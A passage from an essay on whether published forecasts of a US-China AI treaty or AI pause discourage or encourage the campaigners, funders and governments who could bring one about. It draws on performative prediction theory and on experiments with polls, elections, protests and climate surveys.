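The shape of the curve depends on why people act on the odds. One reason is that their contribution might be *pivotal*, meaning that a joint effort would fail without it. Suppose that 100 advocacy groups could join a campaign for an AI treaty, which succeeds if at least 50 do. A group that cares only about the result should ask how likely its own participation is to decide the outcome. That happens only if exactly 49 of the other 99 groups join. If each of them joins independently with probability *q*, the chance of this is C(99, 49) × *q*⁴⁹ × (1 − *q*)⁵⁰, where C(99, 49) is the number of ways to choose 49 groups out of 99. The table gives the results, along with the campaign's chance of success if each of the 100 groups joins with probability *q*.

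| Chance that each group joins | Chance that the campaign succeeds | Chance that one group is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 40% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 54% | 8.0% |
| 60% | 98% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 99.999% | 0.001% |

If a treaty is worth $1 million to a group and joining costs it $10,000, the group should join only when the chance that its joining decides the outcome is above 1%. In the table, that means joining when it expects 40% or 50% of the others to join, and staying out when it expects 30%, 60% or 70%. Groups may therefore stay out both when success looks hopeless and when it looks assured. A published forecast would raise participation if it made a hopeless campaign look difficult, and lower it if it made a close campaign look safe. A higher forecast could thus lead the same group to join one year and stay out the next.

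These tiny figures also depend on the group being sure of *q*. If it considers every value of *q* from 0 to 1 equally likely, its chance of being pivotal is exactly 1%. So a forecast could discourage a group by making it more certain of either failure or success.

The number of participants matters too. With ten groups, of which five must join, the chance of being pivotal is 17% if the others each join with probability 0.3, and 7% if they join with probability 0.7. In both cases, joining is still worthwhile for a group that values the treaty at a hundred times the effort. A treaty between two states needs both of them, so each is pivotal whenever the other signs. The more likely the other is to sign, the more reason each state has to make the effort. On this reasoning, high odds might make campaigners complacent but would encourage the negotiating governments.

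All of this assumes that published odds change people's beliefs about who else will join, which they might not. An activist who sees a 5% chance of a treaty may conclude that other groups are giving up, and change her estimate of *q*. She may equally conclude that the US Senate would never ratify it, which makes joining less worthwhile but gives her no information about the other groups. If the groups talk to each other every week, she probably knows more about their plans than any forecaster does.

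People may also follow each other for reasons unrelated to being pivotal. In Palacio-Vera's model, a very large number of people each decide whether to cooperate, and none can affect the result alone. "Trackers" cooperate if they expect enough others to, perhaps because they would be ashamed to stay out. "Hermits" cooperate if they expect too few others to, because the common good seems to be in danger. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam are hermits.

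He finds that if almost everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling, so a public prediction that everyone believes can come true even if it would have been false had it stayed private. The forecaster's main problem is then getting people to believe her. If there are many hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people will believe her. This is a theoretical result about crowds who revise their expectations after each mistake. Campaigners for an AI treaty might behave this way too, but they get far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes than commuters do. Evidence from elections, protests and climate policy is relevant to whether trackers or hermits are more common.

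### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Machine-learning researchers came to the problem much later, because they had usually assumed that a model's predictions don't change the world. But if a bank's model predicts that a customer will default, the bank may charge her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues gave a general account of such cases, which they called *performative prediction*. Instead of a response curve, they used a "distribution map", which gives the data that would result from deploying each possible model.

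Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a model can be good in two senses under this framework. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have lower error on the data that it has brought about. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that it would itself bring about. The two are the same when predictions don't affect outcomes.

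The rising curve shows how the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. If a platform publishes 10%, the true chance of a treaty is 10%, and the forecast's expected Brier score is 0.09. No other forecast would score better given a 10% chance, so 10% is stable. But if the platform publishes 0%, the true chance falls to 5%, and the forecast gets a better expected score of 0.05. The optimal forecast is therefore 0%, although it is wrong.

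Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such an improvement into *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, and *steering*, which means moving the world towards something easier to predict. In terms of learning, switching from 10% to 0% is a mistake, since it would worsen the score from 0.09 to 0.10 if the true chance stayed the same. But the switch also steers, by making a treaty less likely, and this cuts the score from 0.10 to 0.05. The forecaster's score therefore improves overall without her having learned anything about treaties.

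A forecaster can also tell more easily that her forecast is stable than that a better one exists. She can check stability against her own results, but to find the optimum, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, she would have to know how the world would have responded to all the forecasts she didn't publish. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

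The 2020 paper also proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the world's reaction is weak enough. In repeated retraining, a modeller deploys a model, collects the new data, fits a new model and starts again. For a single probability graded by squared error, "weak enough" means that raising the published forecast by one percentage point always moves the true probability by less than one point, up or down. The rising and falling curves meet this condition, but the S-shaped curve fails it around 20%.

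Accuracy isn't always the aim. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two medical cases. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that keeps her at home, which is a good outcome even though the prediction was wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction. These are predictions about individuals, made by people who control the treatment. A public forecast of a treaty is closer to the single economic forecasts that worried Morgenstern, because one number reaches everybody and nobody controls the response.

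Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question without assuming continuity. He proved that a forecaster can always find a calibrated way of making forecasts, even if the world's response to them is discontinuous and she doesn't know what it is. She uses a method that corrects its past errors, records the forecasting rule it produces in each round, and picks one of those rules at random for each new forecast.

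Even when a forecast makes the true chance of an event jump, a forecaster can be right on average by choosing between nearby numbers at random. If a minister makes a treaty 15% likely when the published forecast is below 10% and 5% likely otherwise, no single forecast is correct. But a platform could toss a coin and publish either 9.9% or 10%. The true chance would then be 15% half the time and 5% half the time, which averages to 10%, almost exactly the average of the published forecasts. Over many such treaties, about 10% of those with a forecast of "about 10%" would happen.

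But calibrated forecasts of this kind can be worthless. Perdomo gives an example in which the true probability is one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and just over 50% is almost perfectly calibrated. Her expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as for someone who always answers 50%, so her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If she published 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, and if she published 100%, it would happen 99% of the time. Either forecast would cut her error to 0.01, so the calibrated forecasts are about the worst available to her.

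An observer couldn't tell this from her record. The events she forecasts are unpredictable only because she keeps saying 50%, but they come out like tosses of a fair coin, so an observer would conclude that they are impossible to predict. Perdomo invented this example, and AI diplomacy follows forecasts far less closely. Still, the example shows that good calibration can't rule out a performative effect, even a very strong one.

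Perdomo's method for finding calibrated forecasts also needs many rounds of the same kind of question. His theorem sets an upper limit on the average error, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows. At 95% confidence, even for the simplest test of calibration, the main term of that limit is about 69 percentage points after 100 rounds and 7 points after 10,000. Actual errors could be much smaller than these worst-case limits. But governments negotiate a major arms-control or technology treaty perhaps a few times in a decade, and a question about a US-China AI treaty by 2030 resolves once.

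## Do low published odds discourage the people who could bring a treaty about?

Suppose a foundation officer is deciding whether to pay for two years of work on an AI treaty between the US and China. She sees that forecasters think a treaty is unlikely and spends the money on something else. If enough people do the same, the forecast helps to prevent a treaty. A low forecast does harm in this way only if four things are true: advocates, funders or officials see it, it lowers their own estimate of the chance of a treaty, they do less as a result, and the work they would have done would have made a treaty more likely.

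### Who has made the argument

Nobody seems to have worked out how this argument applies to published probabilities of AI pauses or treaties. The closest work is an essay about pessimism in general, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Grace complained that people who feared AI might kill everyone had barely considered trying to slow it down. They told her that any delay would be too short to matter, or that persuading enough people was absurdly ambitious. Yet some of them had spent fifteen years trying to design a safe superhuman AI, which is also very ambitious.

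Grace called this a "can't do attitude" and compared it to inviting a friend to the beach who raises one small, solvable problem after another until it is nearly dinner. She complained that people who had decided a goal was hopeless never looked for ways to reach it. But these people had picked up their pessimism from each other, and her essay doesn't mention published forecasts.

Other writers have worried about the habit of describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. In an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), the editors argue that the race framing is powerful more because it can become self-fulfilling, by narrowing the choices politicians consider, than because it is accurate. Palladium's *The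 AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* blames lobbying in particular, and quotes a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that China would use a lead in AI to force American companies to share user data. None of these writers discusses probabilities.

Some of the people Grace argued with would reply that they were right about the odds. She quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

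Scholars of international relations also give reasons for low odds. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers whose authors agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing each know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first.

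If the pessimism is justified, a low probability is accurate, and hiding it would mislead the foundation officer. But an accurate forecast can still discourage people. On the S-shaped curve for an invented treaty, either 2% or 70% was correct if the platform published it. The reasons for pessimism explain why governments might refuse a treaty, but not whether publishing a number makes refusal more likely.

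### Do they see the number?

Most of the officials who could bring about a treaty probably don't see the published odds. In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who had long promoted prediction markets, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* why they had not revolutionised society as he had predicted. Their monthly trading had grown from millions of dollars to billions. His main example was a market that gave a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month. Traders had put $6 million into it, but news articles about the protests in Iran didn't mention it, though readers would want to know whether the protests would topple the regime.

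Alexander thought that some official in the US State Department might change plans slightly if the odds were 40% instead of 20%. If journalists ignored a $6 million market on a crisis in the headlines, a minister is unlikely to have heard of Kalshi's thinly traded pause contract. He also suggested that the markets might cover the wrong questions. The questions behind important disagreements, such as whether selling American chips to China would help it win the AI race, often take years to settle or are hard to resolve, and a treaty question has both problems.

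Since then, odds on Anthropic's pause and share sale have reached investors, as the October 2026 coverage showed. Funders of work on AI risk are another likely audience, because some of them pay for forecasting. There are few of these funders, so a handful of readers could matter. But funders who follow forecasts closely are more likely to know how few people made them and how the question defined a treaty.

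### Does it lower their estimate?

Numbers change what people expect in politics. In a field experiment by Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) that showed American voters different polls, those who saw a close poll came to think the election was closer, though they were no more likely to vote. But these were ordinary voters with little other information. A diplomat who has spent a year in talks with China has her own view of the odds, and would probably ask why forecasters disagreed with her before changing it.

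A published forecast can lower a reader's estimate only if her estimate was higher than the forecast. Someone who has heard for years that the US and China are in an AI race may consider a treaty almost impossible. If she then learns that in October 2024 Metaculus users put the chance of one by 2030 at 20%, she may become more hopeful.

The only relevant experiment about AI is a pilot with 42 people, recruited from a Telegram channel for readers of an online forum where AI risk is a regular subject. About half first read a scenario in which they were the US president and learned that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, that China would soon give the AI control of its military, and that their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Of these readers, 38% chose to authorise the strike. All the participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between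 the US and China within the next hundred years.

| Event in the next 100 years | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

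Reading about a crisis made people more optimistic about cooperation, which is the opposite of what we might have expected. The combined result had a p-value of 0.040, so if the scenario had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. With around 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could account for much of the difference. People who are optimistic about one kind of cooperation also tend to be optimistic about the others, so the four rows are not independent evidence.

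The experiment tested what changes people's estimates. It did not test whether those estimates affect people's effort, since no participant saw a published probability or had a chance to give money or time to a treaty campaign afterwards.

The group that didn't read the scenario gave mutual inspections a 23% chance over a century, while Metaculus users gave a US-China treaty a 37% chance by 2040. The Metaculus question was broader, but it covered only about sixteen years. If the participants had seen the Metaculus forecast, many would presumably have raised their estimates. They were also the sort of people who might campaign for a treaty, so a forecast that looks discouraging to an outsider could have encouraged them.

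### Do they then do less?

No experiment has tested whether people who see low odds of an AI treaty work less hard for one, so the evidence comes from polls, elections and climate policy. Most of it concerns the bandwagon effect that Simon considered when he wrote about election forecasts. But polls measure how many people want something, and that share can be far from the forecast chance that it will happen.

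In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and paying for elections with public money. After some unrelated questions, participants read that a certain percentage of Americans supported each policy, a percentage that the researchers had picked at random between 20% and 80%. The participants then answered the original questions again.

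People who read that 80% of the public supported a policy ended up about 8 points more favourable to it than people who read that 20% did, or roughly one point of support for every seven points in the poll. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for election funding, and was statistically significant only for free trade. Free trade didn't divide people by party, and one participant in five started almost exactly in the middle.

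When Rothschild and Malhotra allowed for the strength of people's views, their estimates implied that the same change in the poll moved someone who started at 50 by about 19 points and someone who started at 0 or 100 hardly at all. So a low number is unlikely to turn a treaty campaigner against treaties, but it might make an official or a voter who had never thought much about them less supportive.

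A working-paper version of the research also tested the probability that a policy would pass. Polls changed people's attitudes, but probabilities did not. This is the most direct evidence available on published odds, and it counts against the discouragement argument, but it is thin. The published article omits the comparison and suggests prediction market prices as a subject for future research, and a small experiment could easily miss a modest effect. Someone could also stop working for a treaty while wanting it as much as ever, so unchanged attitudes don't show that effort is unchanged.

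*The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,113 Americans voted on how to divide $1,200 between campaign groups. They voted on abortion, the environment, firearms and immigration, with three groups to choose from on each. Among participants who saw polls before voting, the most popular option gained an extra 7% of the votes on average, at the expense of both the others. The effect was similar across issues and voting systems. But participants paid nothing to vote and lost their $2 participation fee if they refused to choose, so Farjam could observe which group they backed, but not whether they would otherwise have bothered to vote.

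A later experiment, Farjam and Loxbo's *Social conformity or attitude persistence?* (2024), comes closer to measuring effort because it asked Americans to donate to organisations on opposing sides of seven contentious issues. Polls led moderates to abandon minority positions. If treaty odds worked the same way, campaigns would lose their lukewarm supporters before their committed ones.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In one with 23,421 Dutch participants, simple poll results did not change how people intended to vote, but stressing that a party was gaining in the polls increased its support. A headline that the odds of a treaty had doubled to 10% might therefore encourage people even if a headline giving only the 10% figure would not. In the encyclopedia entry *Bandwagon Effect*, Schmitt-Beck (2016) concludes that the bandwagon effect is real but usually weak, and that it depends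 on specific conditions.

Researchers also disagree about whether bad news has more effect than good. Rothschild and Malhotra's working paper found that low public support made people less supportive themselves, while high support did not make them more so. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, in *How do opinion polls affect voters?*, found the reverse in Denmark, where polls had the strongest effect for parties that were gaining support. The argument that low odds discourage people depends on bad news having an effect, and only one of these results clearly supports that.

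People may also give up on a cause they still like. Political scientists have found that voters desert candidates whose chances are falling even when they think no worse of them, which suggests they are trying not to waste their votes. In laboratory elections run by Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2012), participants were more likely to pay the cost of voting when they expected their own side to be further ahead. Psychologists have found that people who believe a group can succeed are more likely to join it, though joining may also make them more confident. These findings fit the foundation officer's decision better than the poll experiments do, because she can turn to other causes.

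The largest body of data on what people expect of each other comes from climate policy. Economists surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country.

Each extra percentage point in someone's guess of the share of others willing to pay went with a 0.46-point increase in their own chance of being willing. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise the share willing to pay by about 12 points. But people tend to assume that others are like them, so the willingness may have partly caused the guess. What people tell an interviewer also differs from what they pay, though in a separate American sample, those who said they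 would give 1% donated 43% more to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't.

The economists suggested that people may see slow progress on climate change and wrongly conclude that few others want action. A reader of low treaty odds could make the same mistake. If the public in both countries strongly favoured a treaty but the two governments didn't trust each other's inspectors, the forecast would be low, and campaigners who took it as a sign of weak public support would have more allies than they thought.

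Governments may react differently from campaigners, and Grace's essay contains a simple model of how. Two players can each build a powerful AI or hold back, and building costs one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose the ten units they own. If there is no disaster and only one has built, the builder takes the other's ten units. The expected payoffs for the first player are these:

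| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If *q* is the chance that the other holds back, the average loss is *q* + 6(1 − *q*) from building and 10(1 − *q*) from holding back. These are equal when *q* is 0.8, so a player should hold back only if she thinks the other is at least 80% likely to do the same. A president who used a 5% treaty forecast as her estimate of *q* would build.

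She would be misreading the forecast, because China might hold back without a treaty, or sign one and cheat. Grace also invented the payoffs, and points out that different payoffs would change the game. If disaster is very unlikely, both players should build regardless of what they expect the other to do, and if it is nearly certain, neither should build. Published odds could matter only between these extremes, and only if a government trusted forecasters more than its own intelligence agencies.

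### Do insiders respond more than voters?

The best-developed claim that published odds influence powerful people is in *Price as Focal Point*, a preprint about prediction markets. Nechepurenko (2026) argues that prices can act as *focal points*, options that people settle on because each expects the others to notice them too. Suppose ten donors each privately doubt that a candidate can win, but none wants to be the first to leave. If they have all seen the same falling price, and each knows that the others have seen it, they may all leave at once because each now expects the others to go, even though nobody has learned much about the candidate.

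Nechepurenko expects this to happen when a price is public and easy to read, a change in it lasts, outsiders trust the market, and the people watching need to coordinate without knowing what the others will do. He expects weaker effects when the price soon reverses or when people have other numbers to look at. AI treaties meet the coordination condition, since campaigners and governments have to guess each other's intentions. They fit the other conditions poorly, because the pause markets were thin, and Metaculus and Manifold showed different figures for the same event.

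He multiplies measures of three of these features to get a Signal Credibility Index. The first measures persistence, and is the variance of price changes over 30 minutes divided by six times the variance over five minutes. It equals 1 if the price moves at random, and is higher if moves tend to continue and lower if they tend to reverse. The second is close to 1 when nearly all orders are on one side and close to 0 when buyers and sellers are evenly matched. The third is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each trader's share of all positions. It is 0.99 with a hundred equal traders and zero when a single trader holds everything, so the index is close to zero for a market dominated by one person, however much its price moves.

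Nechepurenko applied the index to Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory after three events in 2024:

| Event | Immediate price change | Change after four hours | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Trump debate, June | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump, July | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal, July | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | 0.22 |

He predicts that, of the three events, only the assassination attempt moved prices strongly enough to coordinate donors, journalists and party officials. The scores are rough because he had no figures for how concentrated the trading was, assumed the same level for all three events, and judged the balance of buying and selling from other researchers' descriptions.

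More seriously, the index predicts social force but does not measure changed behaviour. It uses only trading data, and Nechepurenko did not check whether donors moved money or officials changed plans after a high score. He does not say how high a score must be before people react, and he acknowledges that the size of the effect is an open question. He also acknowledges that donors see polls, private party research and the news as well as market prices.

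Biden's withdrawal shows how hard it is to separate the effect of published odds from the effect of the events that move them. The price of a Polymarket contract on his withdrawal rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew three weeks later. Donors had watched the same debate, so they might have deserted him even without a market. Nechepurenko treats the price as vivid but short-lived because the index for the debate was low. But that index comes from the contract on Trump's victory, whose price fell back, not the one on Biden's withdrawal.

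For treaties, his most important claim is that elites are far more sensitive to market prices than voters are. He presents this as settled in the literature, citing one study by Rothschild and Malhotra and another by Farjam. Both studies were of members of the public, and neither compared them with elites. The claim may still be true, since a donor or a minister has more to gain from backing the winner, and her choices are easier to change than a voter's loyalties. But she also has better private information, and the poll experiments found the weakest effects among people whose minds were already made up.

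### Would their effort have mattered?

Grace answers people who consider restraint hopeless by listing valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Biologists organised a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists in many countries have barely pursued human cloning, without any explicit agreement between those countries as far as she knows. Individual choices evidently mattered in these cases, but the cases are less encouraging about treaties, because people held back without one.

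Public support is also only loosely connected to law. In the climate survey, countries whose people more strongly approved of fighting global warming had passed more climate laws and policies, but the correlation was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between countries. The leading AI companies carried on after the 2023 open letter, and the partial pauses of August 2026 came in response to their own agents' behaviour.

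Arguments about whether AI can be slowed down may have changed how hard people worked to slow it. One reader of Grace's essay recalled that they and many others took up slowing down AI as a goal around the time the essay appeared. If Grace persuaded them that the goal wasn't hopeless, low published odds might convince others that it is. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, which gave the same people a new reason to want a slowdown.

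Some invented numbers illustrate the possible size of the effect. Suppose that one in five of the people who could help bring about a treaty sees a 10% forecast. Each of them had thought the chance was 20% and moves halfway towards the forecast, to 15%. If each percentage point lost cuts a reader's effort by 0.5%, which is close to the figure from the climate survey, those readers do 2.5% less and total effort falls by 0.5%. Even if the chance of a treaty falls in proportion to total effort, it drops only from 10% to 9.95%.

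Averages like these don't show the case that would matter most, in which the talks depend on one official. If reading the forecast gave her a one-in-ten chance of giving up, the chance of a treaty would fall from 10% to 9%. Nobody has identified such an official, and researchers would struggle to do so, since she would have little reason to admit that a forecast had changed her mind.

### Working on a long shot

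Low odds are also a poor reason to give up. The foundation officer should care mainly about how much her grant would change the chance of a treaty. If a treaty would prevent $1 trillion of harm, a $10 million grant is worthwhile when it raises that chance by more than a thousandth of a percentage point, whether the starting point is 5% or 20%. Grace similarly argues that a year's delay is valuable even if people use only a tiny part of it well, because it gives the world eight billion extra person-years before dangerous AI arrives.

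But this reasoning can justify almost any grant. Nobody can measure a change of a thousandth of a point, so the funder can never find out whether her money achieved it. She may reasonably take the published odds into account, because a treaty that skilled forecasters consider very unlikely probably faces obstacles her grant won't remove.

Some people take up causes that look unpromising. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, later campaigned for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, although he had written that companies holding back would buy only a little time. Campaigners founded PauseAI in 2023 to press for a treaty that no government was negotiating. These examples don't show that low odds are harmless, because people discouraged by the odds leave no record and don't found organisations.

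A low forecast can also attract people who take it as a sign that a cause is neglected. The first people to work on a problem often find the easiest things to do, and Grace treated her colleagues' lack of interest as a reason to look harder. But readers can't tell from a low probability alone whether nobody has tried or many have tried and failed. Studies of elections disagree about whether voters rally to the losing side, so it is unclear how often low forecasts attract people.

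Pessimism can also redirect effort instead of reducing it. The Perry World House collection includes proposals for new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses, from contributors who doubt that traditional arms control would work. If the foundation officer read a 5% forecast and funded work on such an arrangement instead, the forecast would have made a treaty slightly less likely. It might also have improved the chance that governments controlled the technology in some other way, which a forecasting question about treaties would not measure.

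## Do high published odds make people relax or race ahead?

If the foundation officer had read that an AI treaty was 70% likely instead of 5%, she might decide that the campaign could manage without her money. A legislator who read the same forecast might shelve his AI safety bill, expecting the treaty to replace it soon. The head of an AI company might move up next year's largest training run to finish it before anyone could forbid it.

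These reactions work differently, though people who worry about high odds tend to treat them as the same. The officer may be *free-riding*, which means leaving others to provide a shared benefit because she expects them to do it. The legislator may be doing the same, if he expects other countries to limit AI on his country's behalf. The company doesn't want the limits at all and is trying to act before they arrive, so it isn't free-riding. Free-riding makes a treaty less likely, so the forecast is self-defeating. Racing may leave the chance of a treaty unchanged, so the forecasting question could still resolve Yes, but the treaty would be less useful because the model it should have prevented would already exist.

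### Voters who think the result is settled

The closest experiment on complacency concerns elections. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) had 1,171 members of an online survey panel play a voting game. Players started with $15 and played five rounds, each time on a randomly chosen team. Voting cost $1, and players believed it improved their team's chances. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw forecasts of their team's vote share and probability of winning. They thought the figures came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had picked them at random.

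Voting was 3.4 points lower when the probability of winning was 20 points away from 50% than when it was exactly 50%, and 6.9 points lower when it was 40 points away. The forecast share of the vote made no detectable difference. The researchers also found no sign that the effect depended on whether a team was ahead or behind, so a 10% chance of winning reduced voting about as much as a 90% chance.

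The game therefore supports the worry about low odds as much as the worry about high ones. If treaty campaigners behaved like these players, they would work harder as the published odds rose from 10% to 30%, and would relax only above 50%. All the Metaculus forecasts of a US-China treaty were below 50%. But a treaty campaign isn't a contest between two equal teams, so its turning point could be different.

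The players weren't calculating whether their votes would decide the result. Winning instead of losing was worth $4 and a vote cost $1, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of being decisive. That chance shrinks quickly as a group grows, yet group size made no difference, either in groups of 4 to 21 or when the researchers told players that their group had anywhere from about 30 to about 500 members. Players seem to have asked themselves roughly whether the result was still open, and judged this from the published probability. Campaigners who reason this way would respond to treaty odds even if the odds gave them no information about how useful their own work was.

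In a separate survey, the same researchers showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Respondents who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%. Respondents who instead read that she had an 87% chance of winning, which described the same close race, expected her to win in a landslide with 64.6%.

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said the paper should not have been published because its participants were underconfident. He was probably thinking of another result from the survey, in which respondents who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put it at only about 70%. But as someone else in the debate pointed out, people can lower a probability and still think the race is decided.

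The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). He agreed that probabilities make people expect more lopsided results, and noted that a rival team, Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, had found this too. But they detected no significant effect on whether people intended to vote, even after pooling 854 people from four studies. A member of Westwood's team replied that 93% of their own survey respondents had also said they would vote. Respondents could say this for free, and the effect appeared only when voting cost money.

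That is a good answer to Urminsky and Shen, but an online game involving a dollar is very different from an election. The close polls in Gerber and colleagues' field experiment didn't raise turnout. The strongest contrary evidence comes from France, where some overseas territories used to be still voting when exit polls came out. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that estimated this reduced turnout there by 12 points. However, exit polls make the result nearly certain, unlike a 70% forecast. Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

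Urminsky also pointed out that probabilities distort people's beliefs most when one side is far ahead, which is also when a few missing votes matter least. Similarly, if a treaty was 95% likely, its campaigners might relax and it might be signed anyway. The harm would be greatest for a treaty that looked safe only because everyone expected the campaign to continue. A forecaster who publishes 70% has presumably assumed that the funders will keep paying. If each funder takes 70% to be the chance of a treaty without her own grant, and they all withdraw, the chance will fall below 70%.

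### Protesters who learn that others are coming

Protests may be a better guide to campaigns than elections are, because campaigns need people to give up time repeatedly, while voting is a simple act on a set day. Hong Kong used to hold a pro-democracy march every 1 July. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked university students a week before the 2016 march whether they planned to go, and 17% said yes or probably. The students also guessed how many of the others would say so, with a small payment for accuracy. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the sample the true figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked all 1,234 students whether they had gone.

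| Student's original guess | Change in expected turnout of other students after learning the true figure | Marched, among those not told | Marched, among those told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | +4.5 points | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
| Above 17% | −9.5 points | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Students were less likely to march after learning that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely to march after learning that fewer did. In the pooled sample, each extra percentage point of expected turnout cut a student's own chance of marching by about half a point. That can't hold over large changes, since only 3% of the students marched.

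The numbers of marchers, calculated from the published percentages, are small. The fall among students who had guessed too low was significant only at the 10% level. The rise among those who had guessed too high was larger, but it depends on a comparison group of 113 students, only one of whom marched. If three had marched, the estimated effect would have been 4.6 points instead of 6.4. Still, the effect ran in the same direction in two separate groups, and the usual biases would have pushed the other way. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took high turnout as a sign of a good cause, would have marched more on learning that others were going.

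Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations, and only the first is free-riding. A march needs enough people to impress the government, so a student who thinks it has enough can stay at home. The second is fear, because students thought the police were more likely to crack down on a bigger march. The third is that going to a small march shows more commitment, and the students who turned up after learning that it would be small did have more radical friends. Campaigners for an AI treaty in a democracy have little reason to fear a crackdown, so they might respond less strongly than the students did.

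*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) reports an effect in the same direction from a field experiment on climate protest. Both experiments seem to conflict with the global climate survey, in which people who expected more of others were more willing to contribute money themselves. But the survey couldn't show that the expectations caused the willingness, whereas the Hong Kong researchers changed people's expectations at random and asked what they had done.

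People are sometimes more likely to join a protest if they expect others to come, and the best evidence for this comes from a study that used forecasts. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2021) studied marches by the right-wing party AfD in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and the left-wing protests against them. A week before each event, they used Facebook advertisements to find people who might attend, and showed each person either a high or a low official forecast of turnout on both sides.

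Among people on the right, a high forecast for their own side reduced the intention to attend a protest by 0.15 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 44th percentile. Among people on the left, it raised the intention by 0.17, enough to move someone to about the 57th. Forecasts for the opposing side had no effect. In Berlin the researchers also asked for photographs taken at the protest to check whether people had attended, and these supported the result for the left.

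Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives. The left-wing protesters had closer ties to their movement and a longer record of protesting. Their protests were also more fun, with music and something of a street-party atmosphere, and most Germans approved of them. A bigger crowd made these protests more rewarding. Right-wing protesters were going to an angrier event that most Germans despised, so for them a bigger crowd mainly meant that they weren't needed.

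The Hong Kong march resembled the left-wing German protests in some of these respects, yet its students were still less likely to march when they expected others to. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that free-riding is most likely in a long-running movement, where each march is one of many and the aim is a respectable turnout. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or be crushed, they expect people to join because others do. By that reasoning, campaigners who have pressed for an AI treaty for years would be more inclined to relax when published odds are high than people who protested once, just before a summit. Funders probably would be too, since they don't get the social rewards of marching.

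The Hong Kong result is most relevant to treaty odds that rise because thousands of volunteers have joined. If the odds rise instead because the American president has said he wants a treaty, a campaigner may think a letter to her senator is now more likely to matter.

### States that wait for a treaty

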